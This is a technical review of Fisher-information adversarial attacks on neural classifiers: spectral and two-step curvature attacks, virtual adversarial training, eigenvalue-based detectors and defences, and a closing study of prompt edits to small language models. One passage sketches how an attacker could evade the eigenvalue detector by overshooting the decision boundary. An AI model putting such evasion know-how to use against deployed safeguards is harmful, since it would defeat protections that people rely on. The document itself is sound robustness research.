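G = p₁g₁g₁ᵀ + p₂g₂g₂ᵀ = (p₁/p₂)g₁g₁ᵀ.

This matrix has rank one, and its only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue points along the loss gradient. As long as a step along the gradient raises the loss, the spectral attack and FGM are the same attack.

The smallest case in which they can differ has three classes. Suppose the network has three inputs and uses them directly as its scores, so that J is the identity matrix, and let p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Then

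| G | input 1 | input 2 | input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| input 1 | 0.24 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| input 2 | −0.18 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| input 3 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.09 |

The eigenvalues are 0.41, 0.13 and 0. The zero eigenvalue has eigenvector (1, 1, 1), because adding the same number to all scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. The top eigenvector is (1, −0.90, −0.10). If class 1 is correct, the loss gradient is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). The attacker reverses the top eigenvector to raise the loss, which puts it about 8 degrees from the gradient (cosine 0.99).

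To make class 2 overtake class 1, FGM needs a step of length 0.505 and the spectral attack needs one of 0.492. The shortest possible step has length 0.490 and lowers the first score by as much as it raises the second. The spectral attack is almost optimal here, but its step is only 2.5 per cent shorter than FGM's. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues find that when a network is confident and only two classes matter, the top eigenvector is close to the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores.

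(The example also contradicts a theorem in their paper, which limits the top eigenvalue to the largest pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) times the squared norm of J. That would be 0.24 here, when the eigenvalue is 0.41. A factor of two seems to be missing.)

The two attacks differ more if the network is much more sensitive in some directions than in others. Let p = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and suppose the network responds twice as strongly to changes that raise the second score and lower the third as it does to other changes. The top eigenvector then points in that direction. Moving along it does not change the probability of class 1 at first, so the loss has no slope there and FGM does not use it. FGM needs a step of 0.90 to change the label, and the spectral attack needs 0.78. The shortest step that changes the label combines the two directions and has length 0.59. The spectral attack does not find it because the direction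 that changes the probabilities most need not be the one that changes the label in the shortest distance.

### Computing the eigenvector without the matrix

For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, G would have about 23 billion entries. Zhao and colleagues avoid storing it by using power iteration, which starts from a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix. Since

Gv = Σ pᵢ(gᵢᵀv)gᵢ,

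the program only has to take the inner product of v with each gradient and add up the gradients with the resulting weights. It then rescales v to length 1 and repeats until v stops changing. Each multiplication shrinks the other eigenvectors relative to the top one, so v converges to the top eigenvector unless it happened to start at a right angle to it.

The method still needs a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues randomly sampled about 200 classes according to their probabilities, which reduced the time from 48 to 3.2 seconds. On CIFAR-10, power iteration without sampling took 0.28 seconds, while computing all the eigenvectors of the full matrix took 1.49 seconds. They called the full computation intractable on ImageNet.

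An exact method also avoids computing the full matrix. Zhang and colleagues point out that the C × C matrix with entries √(pᵢpⱼ) gᵢᵀgⱼ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as G. For CIFAR-10 this matrix is only 10 × 10, and multiplying the gradients by its weighted top eigenvector gives the attack direction.

### How much the attack gains

Zhao and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST, a shortened VGG network on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-152 on ImageNet. For each image they searched for the shortest step that changed the label. The table gives the average Euclidean length of these steps and the fooling rate.

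| Dataset | FGM, mean length | Spectral attack, mean length | Reduction (%) | FGM, fooling rate (%) | Spectral attack, fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.80 | 15 | 95.0 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 5 | 95.2 | 97.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.47 | 2 | 100 | 100 |

The spectral attack's gain over FGM is worthwhile on MNIST, small on CIFAR-10 and negligible on ImageNet, where rounding alone could account for most of the difference. The figures have no error bars. FGM also needs only one gradient, while the spectral attack needs one for each class or sampled class. As with AGSM, a fairer comparison would be PGD with the same number of gradients, which is ten on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues also repeated their step as PGD does, but this multiplies the number of gradients again.

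Zhao and colleagues tested on MNIST whether the examples transfer, that is, whether an image made to fool one network also fools another. Two of the four networks had ordinary training. The other two had adversarial training with FGM and used smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. Examples made on the ordinary networks fooled the adversarially trained ones only 23 per cent of the time on average, while examples made in the opposite direction succeeded 81 per cent of the time. They had no firm explanation for this. Because they changed the training and the activation functions together, the experiment can't show which change was responsible. The published results cover only the spectral attack, so they don't show that spectral examples transfer better than FGM examples.

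Every network in this test misclassified all the examples made on it with a budget of 2.0. This is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, in which the attack needed a length of 2.1 to get 90 per cent of the digits misclassified. The transfer test may have included only examples that had already fooled the network they were made on.

The top eigenvalue is also supposed to indicate how vulnerable an image is. In 800 random images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the size of the smallest successful perturbation fell roughly linearly as the logarithm of the eigenvalue rose. A two-class linear classifier behaves the same way. With weights w and a difference s between its scores, its top eigenvalue is p₁p₂‖w‖², and the distance to the boundary is s/‖w‖. When the classifier is confident, p₂ is close to e^(−s), so the logarithm of the eigenvalue falls roughly linearly with the distance. The pattern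 may therefore show little more than that images with confident predictions tend to lie further from the boundary, which would weaken the case for using the eigenvalue as a robustness score.

### What the optimality theorem covers

Zhao and colleagues support the attack with a theorem that its perturbations are "optimal" if they are sufficiently small. By "optimal" they mean that the network does not compress a perturbation, so its length in the input space, measured by the input Fisher metric, equals the length of the resulting change in the space of probabilities.

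The proof divides the directions at x into vertical directions, which G sends to zero, and horizontal directions, which are perpendicular to the vertical ones. The top eigenvector has a positive eigenvalue, so it is horizontal. The network preserves the length of horizontal directions because the input Fisher metric is a pullback metric.

This is a much weaker result than the word "optimal" suggests. The loss gradient is one of the gᵢ, all of which are horizontal, so FGM's direction also satisfies the definition. The top eigenvector is distinguished only by maximising δᵀGδ, and this too is a statement about small steps. The next term in the expansion of D is third order, and G changes along the path. A vector computed at x gives the starting direction of a path but does not determine how the path should turn later. Tron and colleagues therefore regard the one-step method as unreliable where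 the curvature is high.

The theorem also needs a small correction. It assumes that the matrix J_fJ_fᵀ is non-singular, where J_f is the Jacobian of the softmax outputs. This can't be true if J_f includes all C outputs, because they sum to 1 and so their changes sum to zero. Leaving out one class solves the problem, as Shi-Garrier, Bouaynaya and Delahaye (2024) do in *Adversarial Robustness with Partial Isometry*. The theorem also assumes a smooth network, which a ReLU network is not, although Zhao and colleagues report that the attack also works on networks with smooth activations.

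### The same direction in virtual adversarial training

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) used this direction four years before the spectral attack. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced VAT in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* to improve accuracy on ordinary images, especially when most training images have no label. The method looks for the small perturbation that changes the network's prediction the most, then trains the network to change its prediction less under that perturbation. It is "virtual" because it uses the network's current prediction in place of a correct label.

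In virtual adversarial training (VAT), Miyato and colleagues also maximised the KL divergence, observed that its first derivative is zero and took the top eigenvector of its second-derivative matrix. Zhao and colleagues state that their Fisher matrix differs from the one in this earlier work, but they also describe the Fisher matrix as the second-derivative matrix of the KL divergence, which is what Miyato and colleagues use. The two methods approximate the same direction but differ in how they compute it and what they do with it. The spectral attack also uses the label to choose the sign, which VAT does not need.

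VAT chooses a random unit vector d, moves the image by a tiny amount ξd and computes the gradient of D there, instead of computing a gradient for every class. Since the gradient of D is zero at the original image, the result is approximately ξGd, which is one round of power iteration. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) sets ξ to one millionth. With two classes, G has rank one, so a single round gives the top eigenvector up to the error of this approximation. With more classes, a single round works well if the top eigenvalue is much larger than the second.

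In practice one round was enough. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, the test error was 14.18 per cent with one round, 14.19 with two and 14.25 with four. Miyato and colleagues concluded that the top eigenvalue must have been much larger than the second in their networks, but warned that this might not hold for other data or models. The training procedure needed at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

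Choosing the direction carefully was clearly better than choosing it at random. With a smaller network and the same number of labels, the error was 14.9 per cent with VAT and 18.6 per cent with random perturbations. The advantage over FGM was much smaller. On MNIST with all the labels, the error was 0.71 per cent (standard deviation 0.03) with FGM perturbations and 0.64 per cent (0.05) with VAT. These figures measure accuracy on unaltered images, not robustness, but they agree with the earlier comparison: on labelled data, the eigenvector is at best slightly more useful than the gradient. VAT's main advantage is that it also works without labels.

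### Detecting attacks with Fisher information

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the eigenvalues of G tend to grow along the path of an attack, and used these eigenvalues to detect adversarial examples. They computed the 20 largest for each image and trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to separate attacked images from clean and randomly perturbed ones. With ten classes, G has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, so at least eleven of the twenty should have been zero apart from numerical error.

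They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. Across five attacks, the AUC was between 0.93 and 0.99 on MNIST and between 0.80 and 0.99 on CIFAR-10. The detector did better than a combination of two earlier detection methods in nine of the ten cases. On MNIST, a detector trained on one attack also recognised the others, with an AUC of at least 0.89.

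Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, used a different Fisher matrix, which measures how the prediction responds to changes in the network's weights while the image stays fixed. They reasoned that an image is unusual if the network could still learn a lot from it. The full matrix is too large to compute, so they used its trace, or its value along one chosen direction, and flagged an image when this exceeded a threshold. The AUC was 0.92 to 0.94 on MNIST, 0.82 to 0.86 on a set of fruit photographs and 0.77 to 0.79 on CIFAR-10.

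In both studies, the attacks aimed only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool it too. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Wagner that bypassed other detectors by changing the attacker's objective. Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021) say in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization* that sophisticated attacks can generally bypass detection.

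The two-class formula suggests one way to do this. The eigenvalue p₁p₂‖w‖² is large near the boundary, where the probabilities are about equal, and smaller farther away on either side. An attack that stops just beyond the boundary is therefore easy to detect. If the attacker continues until the wrong class is as probable as the right one was before, the eigenvalue returns to its original value. A deep network may not be this symmetrical, and the longer step uses more of the perturbation budget. Even so, high detection rates against attacks that ignore the detector are little evidence that it would catch attacks designed to evade it.

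### Fisher penalties during training

If large eigenvalues make a network vulnerable, one might train it to keep them small. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information*, set out to do this. Three of them had also worked on the spectral attack. They wanted to add the top eigenvalue of G to the training loss, but it was too expensive to compute, so they simplified it in two steps. They first replaced G by the much smaller Fisher matrix of the softmax outputs, and then replaced the top eigenvalue by the sum of all eigenvalues. The penalty that they actually used is

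Σ 1/pᵢ.

The first step removes the Jacobian, which describes how the probabilities respond to the input. The remaining penalty depends only on the probabilities and is smallest when they are all equal. For two classes, it falls from 11.1 to 4 as the probabilities change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5). But if the slope of the scores is fixed, the same change raises the top eigenvalue of G, because p₁p₂ increases from 0.09 to 0.25. The penalty therefore does not suppress the eigenvalue directly, though it may reduce it by discouraging large scores. It works more like label smoothing, a common technique that trains networks to be less confident, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge the similarity.

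The results on MNIST depended on the attack. At a Euclidean length of 6, the spectral attack fooled the defended network on less than 10 per cent of the images, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 98.8 per cent. At the same length and a nearly identical penalty strength, FGM, FGSM and a third one-step attack each fooled it more than 60 per cent of the time. Since the spectral attack is supposed to be at least as strong as FGM, its failure here is better evidence of a problem with the attack than of a robust network. The defence did have some effect on nine standard attacks, including PGD, which needed perturbations 1.2 to 1.7 times as large as before. Shen and colleagues also report lower fooling rates on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, but those tests used the spectral attack too, so they are weak evidence of robustness for the same reason.

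Picot and colleagues dropped the quadratic approximation altogether. The Fisher metric on the probabilities has a known geodesic distance, called the Fisher–Rao distance:

d(p, q) = 2 arccos( Σ √(pᵢqᵢ) ).

Half the squared Fisher–Rao distance agrees with the KL divergence for small changes, but the two can differ considerably for large ones. Picot and colleagues trained networks on PGD examples while penalising the squared Fisher–Rao distance between the predictions before and after the attack. They compared this with TRADES, an established method that penalises the KL divergence instead. Under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.5 per cent with the Fisher–Rao distance and 50.5 per cent with TRADES. In a second comparison in the same paper, TRADES reached 52.1 per cent, though with about one point less accuracy on clean images. Using the exact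 distance instead of the KL divergence therefore made little difference to robustness.

Shi-Garrier and colleagues returned to the matrix G while still using the Jacobian. Their penalty pushes all the non-zero eigenvalues of G towards a common value, which they choose by comparing the perturbation budget with an estimate of the Fisher–Rao distance to another class. In tests with PGD and AutoAttack, they report better robustness than adversarial training against large perturbations. To make their condition computable, however, they had to replace distances in the input space with lengths in the tangent space at each training image. They note that the condition then no longer guarantees robustness at an arbitrary distance from the image.

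## The two-step spectral attack and its correction for curvature

The one-step spectral attack computes the input Fisher metric at the original image and uses it for the whole step, although the metric changes along the way. Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Adversarial attacks on neural networks through canonical Riemannian foliations*, proposed stopping partway, recomputing the metric and changing direction. They first called this the dog-leg attack, then renamed it the two-step spectral attack in the version published in *Machine Learning* in 2024. In their experiments, the second step raises the fooling rate by up to five points, which they take as evidence that curvature matters for robustness. The gain looks real, but the curvature in their formulas probably doesn't cause it.

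### The geodesic attack problem

Zhao and colleagues maximised the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the attack. Tron and colleagues prefer the geodesic distance under the input Fisher metric, partly because it is the same in both directions. Their attacker's problem is to

maximise vᵀG(x)v over all v with ‖exp_x(v) − x‖₂ ≤ ε.

The vector v is the starting velocity of a geodesic, and vᵀG(x)v is the squared length of the geodesic, measured by the change in the prediction. The constraint applies to the Euclidean length of the same displacement.

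An exact solution would have to follow a geodesic for every candidate v. A geodesic γ obeys the differential equation

γ̈ᵏ + Σ Γᵏᵢⱼ γ̇ⁱγ̇ʲ = 0,

where the coefficients Γ describe how the metric changes from place to place. For a 784-pixel digit there are about 241 million different coefficients at each point. A program can avoid listing them all, but it must still solve the equation again for each candidate, and Tron and colleagues consider this infeasible in practice. According to Ecosyste.ms' *curvnetattack*, a catalogue page that reproduces the README of their code, the code does include an experimental attack along true geodesics, with a warning that it is very slow. The paper reports no results for it.

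### Leaves along which the output stays the same

The kernel of G(x) is the set of directions that have zero length under the metric. If a path's direction at every point lies in the kernel at that point, the predicted probabilities do not change along it. The points reachable from x along such paths form a kernel leaf. A division of a space into leaves is called a foliation.

Tron (2025) uses a globe as an analogy in the slides for his thesis defence, *The Geometry of Neural Networks*. If the output is the latitude of a point, the kernel leaves are the circles of latitude. Transverse leaves cross the kernel leaves at right angles, as meridians cross circles of latitude. An attacker gains nothing by moving along a kernel leaf, so wants to stay on a transverse one. For a classifier of MNIST digits, a kernel leaf normally has 775 dimensions and a transverse leaf has nine.

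Kernel leaves exist wherever the rank of G is constant, but transverse leaves may not, because directions at right angles to the kernel need not fit together into a surface. Tron and Fioresi (2024), in *Manifold Learning via Foliations and Knowledge Transfer*, prove that for ReLU networks the exceptions have measure zero, so a random point is almost never one of them. Within a linear region, the kernel is the same at every point, so the transverse leaves are flat and bend only where two regions meet. A set of measure zero can still matter to an attacker, because a step from one region to another must cross the boundary between them.

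### Deriving the second step

The first step v has length μ < ε and follows the top eigenvector of G(x). The second step w should then

maximise wᵀG(x + v)w over all w with ‖v + w‖₂ ≤ ε.

One could simply compute G at x + v. To show where curvature enters, Tron and colleagues instead approximate it from quantities at x. They use normal coordinates, in which geodesics from x are straight lines and the metric at x is the identity matrix. In these coordinates the metric at x + v is approximately

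I + ⅓R_v, with (R_v)ₘₙ = Σ Rₘₖₗₙvᵏvˡ.

R is the Riemann curvature tensor, which is zero everywhere if the metric is flat. The expansion has no term proportional to v, because the first derivatives of the metric vanish at the origin of normal coordinates.

A matrix P converts pixel changes into normal coordinates. Its rows are √λᵢeᵢᵀ, where λᵢ and eᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of G(x), so PᵀP = G(x). The matrix for the second step becomes

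Pᵀ(I + ⅓R_v)P = G(x) + ⅓PᵀR_vP.

With the constraint on ‖v + w‖, the best w satisfies an equation with an unknown multiplier, which a program would have to find numerically. Tron and colleagues avoid this search by limiting the length of w to ε − μ, which ensures, by the triangle inequality, that v + w is no longer than ε. Under this stricter limit, the best w is the top eigenvector of the matrix above, scaled to length ε − μ.

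The algorithm they print and test does not use this matrix. It has three steps:

1. Take the top eigenvector of G(x), scale it to length μ, and choose the sign that lowers the probability of the original class. This is v.
2. Compute G again at x + v, take its top eigenvector and scale it to ε − μ. This is w.
3. Reverse w if it points against v, and return x + v + w.

### What the curvature formula leaves out

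The formula looks like a cheaper version of the algorithm, but it omits the largest change in the metric. In pixel coordinates,

G(x + v) = G(x) + Σ vᵏ ∂G/∂xᵏ + terms of second order.

The curvature term is second-order. The first-order term disappears in normal coordinates, but it should reappear in the conversion to pixels, because P also changes between x and x + v. The derivation misses this term because it uses P at x for both points. The algorithm computes G at the new point, so it includes all the terms.

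The formula and the algorithm differ most clearly with two classes. The transverse leaves are then curves, which have no intrinsic (metric) curvature however much they bend, so R_v = 0 and the formula gives a second step in the same direction as the first. In the algorithm, the top eigenvector lies along the gradient, so the two-step attack is two steps of FGM, apart from the sign rule for w. Its second step changes direction because the gradient is recomputed at x + v.

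With more than two classes, the curvature tensor R is no longer zero, but it is of little use to the attacker. Substituting zᵢ = 2√pᵢ turns the Fisher metric on the probabilities into the ordinary metric on a sphere of radius 2, which is why the Fisher–Rao distance has the form 2 arccos. Where G has its full rank of C − 1, the network maps each transverse leaf to this sphere without changing lengths, at least locally, so the leaf has the same curvature as the sphere, ¼. This is true at all such points of every classifier, however it was trained, so R cannot be used to distinguish fragile regions from robust ones.

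The size of the correction also follows from the sphere. In normal coordinates, it changes the squared length of w by

⅓wᵀR_vw = −(‖v‖²‖w‖² − (vᵀw)²)/12.

This is zero if w continues straight ahead. If w is perpendicular to v and v has length 1, roughly the distance from probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) to (0.92, 0.08), the reduction is about 8 per cent. (Tron and colleagues leave for future work a singular case in which R_v has an eigenvalue of −3. At full rank it would require ‖v‖ = √12 ≈ 3.46, but no two predictions are more than π apart.)

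In the slides, Tron suggests making networks more robust by training them to have low curvature. As long as the rank is full, training cannot change the intrinsic curvature, but it can change how the leaves bend within pixel space, and the algorithm responds to this bending.

The algorithm does not closely follow a geodesic either, except when there are only two classes. A geodesic's initial velocity determines its whole path, whereas the algorithm recomputes the top eigenvector at x + v. If the two largest eigenvalues swap order between x and x + v, the attack may turn sharply even though the geodesic hardly bends.

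Normal coordinates also require an invertible metric, and G is not invertible. Moving along a kernel leaf adds no length to a path, so the metric does not determine a unique geodesic, and the usual formula for Γ contains the inverse of G. A connection is a rule for comparing directions at neighbouring points, and Tron and colleagues prove that no torsion-free connection is compatible with the metric if the dimension of the kernel varies. They avoid part of the difficulty by considering only the transverse directions. *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* does this more cleanly by computing the connection on the transverse leaf itself, where the metric is invertible.

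The slides show that the numerical rank varies across 100 MNIST digits and is lower for inputs that resemble the training data. Confidence may partly explain this. When a network gives nearly all the probability to one class, every pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is tiny, and a computer may treat small eigenvalues as zero.

### An XOR network by hand

XOR returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. No straight line separates its two classes. Tron and colleagues trained a small network with sigmoid units to compute it so that they could draw the leaves in the plane.

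Let p be the network's probability for class 1. The Fisher information with respect to p is

1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)),

and its pullback to the inputs is

G = ∇p∇pᵀ / (p(1 − p)).

The kernel direction, (∂p/∂x₂, −∂p/∂x₁), is perpendicular to the gradient, so the kernel leaves are the contour lines of p and the transverse leaves are the lines of steepest ascent. In the trained network, the gradient vanishes at a point near (0.5, 0.5), where every direction belongs to the kernel. For OR, whose two classes a straight line can separate, the kernel leaves looked like parallel straight lines.

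A simple formula gives much the same picture and allows exact calculation. Let u = x₁ − ½, t = x₂ − ½ and

p = 1/(1 + e^(16ut)).

At the four corners, p is 0.018 or 0.982. The contour lines are hyperbolas, and the decision boundary consists of the two lines u = 0 and t = 0, which cross at the centre. The transverse leaves turn at a rate of

|u² − t²| / (u² + t²)^(3/2)

radians per unit of distance. Away from the diagonals, where it is zero, this rate grows without limit towards the centre. Tron and colleagues measured the same kind of turning in their trained network with tiny steps of 10⁻⁶. They also found the strongest bending near the centre, but their network bent strongly along the diagonals too.

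Suppose the attack starts at (0.55, 0.54), where p = 0.492 and the prediction is class 0. With a budget of 0.1 and 60 per cent of it in the first step, four ways of using the budget give these results:

| Method | Turn before the second step | Final p | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight step | none | 0.498 | 0 |
| Two steps, curvature tensor | 0° | 0.498 | 0 |
| Two steps, turning rate at the start | 12° | 0.499 | 0 |
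| Two steps, metric computed again | 67° | 0.505 | 1 |

The straight step crosses both boundary lines and lands in the opposite quarter of the square, which also belongs to class 0. Tron and colleagues describe the same failure in their network. The curvature tensor is zero, so it does not help. The turning rate at the start gives the right direction but greatly underestimates the turn, because the leaf bends more sharply closer to the centre. Only the new metric gives a large enough correction.

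But the first step, of length 0.06, had already changed the prediction. The straight attack failed because it overshot, so an attacker who tried several lengths along the same line would have succeeded without a second direction.

The example also shows that maximising the distance, as the geodesic attack problem does, does not guarantee a change of class. Under the Fisher metric, the corner (0, 1), which is in the other class, is 2.60 away from the corner (0, 0). The corner (1, 1) has the same prediction as (0, 0) but is also 2.60 away from it, because any path between them has to raise p to 0.5 and then lower it again.

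For any two-class network with score s, unit gradient n and Hessian H of the score, the turning rate is

‖(I − nnᵀ)Hn‖ / ‖∇s‖.

This has the same form as the ratio that determines whether FGM is reliable, with second derivatives in the numerator and the gradient in the denominator. XOR is therefore more a test of loss curvature than of metric curvature, although Tron and colleagues present it as a test of the latter.

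### Results on XOR

Tron and colleagues attacked a network with eight hidden units at 5,000 random points, with budgets from 0 to 0.5. The first step used 60 per cent of the budget, as in all their experiments. The two-step attack beat the one-step attack by at most half a point when the points came from the whole square, and by almost one point at most when they came from the central square, between 0.4 and 0.6 on each axis.

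The location of the gain fits their prediction that the second step helps most where the leaves bend most. But the gain is small, at one percentage point, or 50 of the 5,000 inputs, and the results come from a single network with no error bars. For points in the central square, the fooling rate of both attacks collapsed soon after the budget passed 0.1. Tron and colleagues attribute this to steps that leave the small square. Many of these steps probably overshoot into the opposite quarter, as in the example above.

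### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The gains on images were larger. Tron and colleagues trained two versions of a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST, one with ReLUs and one with sigmoid units. The published paper adds CIFAR-10. They compared the two spectral attacks with AutoAttack. The table gives fooling rates in per cent at selected Euclidean budgets.

| Network | Budget | One step | Two steps | AutoAttack |
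|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 0.5 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| MNIST, ReLU | 1.5 | 61.4 | 66.6 | 71.6 |
| MNIST, ReLU | 3.0 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 99.7 |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 0.5 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 11.0 |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 1.5 | 59.9 | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 3.0 | 96.3 | 98.1 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 80.9 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.6 | 95.3 | 97.7 | 97.3 |

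The two-step attack outperformed the one-step attack at every tabulated budget. The largest gains were 5.2 points on the MNIST network with ReLUs, at a budget of 1.5, and 5.3 points on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.5.

Tron and colleagues divide the MNIST budgets into three regimes. When the budget is small, exp_x(v) ≈ x + v is accurate enough, and the correction changes few predictions. In the middle range, the correction is essential and still accurate. They argue that when the budget is large, the manifold is too non-linear for the approximation to make sense, and the correction's advantage disappears.

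The figures support the first two regimes better than the third. At a budget of 4, the one-step attack fools the ReLU network on 99.6 per cent of the digits, so a second step can add at most 0.4 percentage points. A fairer measure is the share of the one-step attack's failures that the second step eliminates. On the ReLU network this share is 6 per cent at a budget of 1, 13 per cent at 1.5, 23 per cent at 2, 50 per cent at 3 and 75 per cent at 4. The last figure is rough because the one-step attack failed on only about 40 digits at that budget, and the two-step attack on about ten. On CIFAR-10 the share levels off at about half. Neither dataset shows any sign that the second step stops working at large budgets.

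The published abstract describes the attack as more efficient at all budgets. This is true compared with the one-step attack, but AutoAttack does better at mid-range budgets on all three networks. Tron and colleagues acknowledge this in the text and note that AutoAttack takes many more steps. They also observe that, for perturbations of the same Euclidean length, AutoAttack's largest change to a single pixel is usually bigger, which might make its changes easier to see.

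Surprisingly, an attack with only two steps beats AutoAttack at the smallest budgets. This may be because AutoAttack keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, while the two-step algorithm as printed does not. The background of an MNIST digit is exactly 0, so an attack that allows negative pixel values has many more directions available. If this is the explanation, the comparison is biased towards the spectral attacks.

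### The length of the second step

The paper is inconsistent about how long the second step may be. The algorithm gives it length ε − μ, which is 0.4ε after a first step of 0.6ε. Proposition 5.9, in the part on XOR, instead requires

‖v‖² + ‖w‖² = ε²,

which gives 0.8ε. The two lengths would be compatible with a budget of ε if the steps were perpendicular. If they point the same way, the image moves by 1.4ε, well over the budget. A figure in the paper and a slide from Tron's defence also show √(ε² − μ²), next to the triangle inequality that should give ε − μ.

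The MNIST results agree much better with 0.4ε. On the sigmoid network, the two-step attack has a fooling rate of 34 per cent at a budget of 1, whereas interpolating the one-step rates gives about 54 per cent for a single step of 1.4. At a budget of 0.5, where the direction has less distance over which to change, the two-step rate is 13 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent for a single step of 0.7. If the steps were 0.6ε and 0.8ε and nearly aligned, the two-step rates should have been much closer to these one-step rates.

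This remains unresolved for the XOR curves. According to the text, the experiment used the printed algorithm, but Proposition 5.9 belongs to the same example, and the README gives only the first step's share of the budget, 60 per cent. Since the advantage was at most about one point, even a small excess in length could account for it.

The 0.4ε rule has the opposite fault, because an attack that turns does not use its full budget. In the worked example, the budget was 0.1, but the point ends only 0.084 from where it started. The MNIST comparison may therefore slightly understate what a second step can achieve.

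### A second gradient without the geometry

Evaluating the network a second time would probably help even if the attacker ignored the Fisher metric, just as recomputing the gradient helps PGD. To attribute the gain to geometry, one would need to compare the two-step spectral attack with an ordinary two-step attack.

AutoAttack was the only iterative baseline in the paper. It combines four attacks and runs some of them for 100 iterations, so the comparison provides little evidence about two-step attacks. Tron and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give their own attack 100 steps. A simpler comparison would give FGM two steps, of 0.6ε and 0.4ε. For a classifier with ten classes, this needs two gradients, while the two-step spectral attack needs 20 because it computes the full Jacobian twice. PGD with 20 steps would use the same number of gradients. The code supports APGD, an improved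 form of PGD, and the README gives a command that runs it alongside both spectral attacks on MNIST, but the paper does not report the result.

On XOR, the outcome of the two-step FGM comparison is predictable because the attacks differ only in their sign rule. The attacks may also be similar on images, at least in the confident, nearly two-class cases that Zhang and colleagues describe.

The link to the data is even weaker. In the thesis *The geometry of neural networks*, Tron (2025) takes the improved attack as a sign that "the geometry of the data is key" to robustness. But in backup slides for the thesis defence, Tron states that this geometry is not that of the manifold hypothesis and lists the connection between them as an open question. The algorithm does not depend on where natural images lie. It uses only the network's probabilities and their first derivatives at two points, the second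 of which need not look like a digit.

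## How far a local metric predicts a finite change

The two-step spectral attack recomputes the metric partway because the metric at the original image may be inaccurate farther from that image. How quickly the error grows with distance has to be measured. Language models are convenient for this because one run on an edited prompt gives the true change in output, which can be compared with the change the metric predicted.

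### Ranking edits to a prompt

Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) studied two small language models in *Prompt Geometry*, the chat model Qwen3-0.6B, with 600 million parameters, and the older GPT-2-small, with 124 million. These models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and compute a probability for every possible next token. The input Fisher metric is defined as it is for an image classifier, with embeddings in place of pixels and next tokens in place of classes.

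The prompts were 200 customer messages to a fictional bank. Cavanagh and colleagues made 50 edits to each message, each replacing one token with another whose embedding was close to it. The edits to a message were nearly equal in Euclidean length, but their effects differed greatly. In "someone stole my card can you shut it down", changing "shut" to "shuts" left Qwen3's reply almost the same, while changing "you" to "Vous" made the model answer in French.

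If δ is the difference between the two prompts' embeddings, the Fisher metric can give a distance between them in three ways:

- at the original prompt: √(δᵀG(x)δ)
- averaged over both prompts: ½[ √(δᵀG(x)δ) + √(δᵀG(x + δ)δ) ]
- integrated along the straight path: ∫₀¹ √(δᵀG(x + tδ)δ) dt

Cavanagh and colleagues compared each distance with a symmetric version of the KL divergence between the two predictions. The table gives the rank correlation over the 50 edits of a message, averaged over all messages. A value of 1 means that the distance puts the edits in the same order as the divergence does, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

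| Distance | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2-small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Fisher, original prompt only | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Fisher, edited prompt only | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Fisher, average of both | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Fisher, integrated along the path | 0.90 | 0.94 |

On Qwen3, the metric at the original prompt predicted the effect of an edit no better than Euclidean distance did. It ranked the change to "Vous" 26th of 50 edits, although that change had the largest effect. Replacing function words, such as pronouns and prepositions, changed the output most on both models, but the metric rated those edits the mildest.

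Only the integrated distance was accurate on both models, because it measures the prediction's whole path from its old value to its new one. The Fisher length of each small step is the distance the prediction moves, and the integrated distance adds these lengths up. The total can't be less than the Fisher–Rao distance between the two predictions, and it is much greater only if the path is roundabout. The high correlations therefore show that the predictions moved fairly directly, but not that anyone could have foreseen the change from the original prompt.

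### Between the two prompts

The metric is larger in the middle of the path than at its ends. Just past the midpoint, the Fisher length of the same small step rose to a median of about 1.6 times its average at the two ends on Qwen3, and 4.2 times on GPT-2. Cavanagh and colleagues note that a point partway between two embeddings is not the embedding of any token, and that the models are more sensitive at such points than at real prompts. If the metric had risen by the same factor for every edit, the ranking would not have changed, so the improvement from 0.47 to 0.94 on GPT-2 means that the rise varied a great deal between edits in a way that the metric at the ends did not predict.

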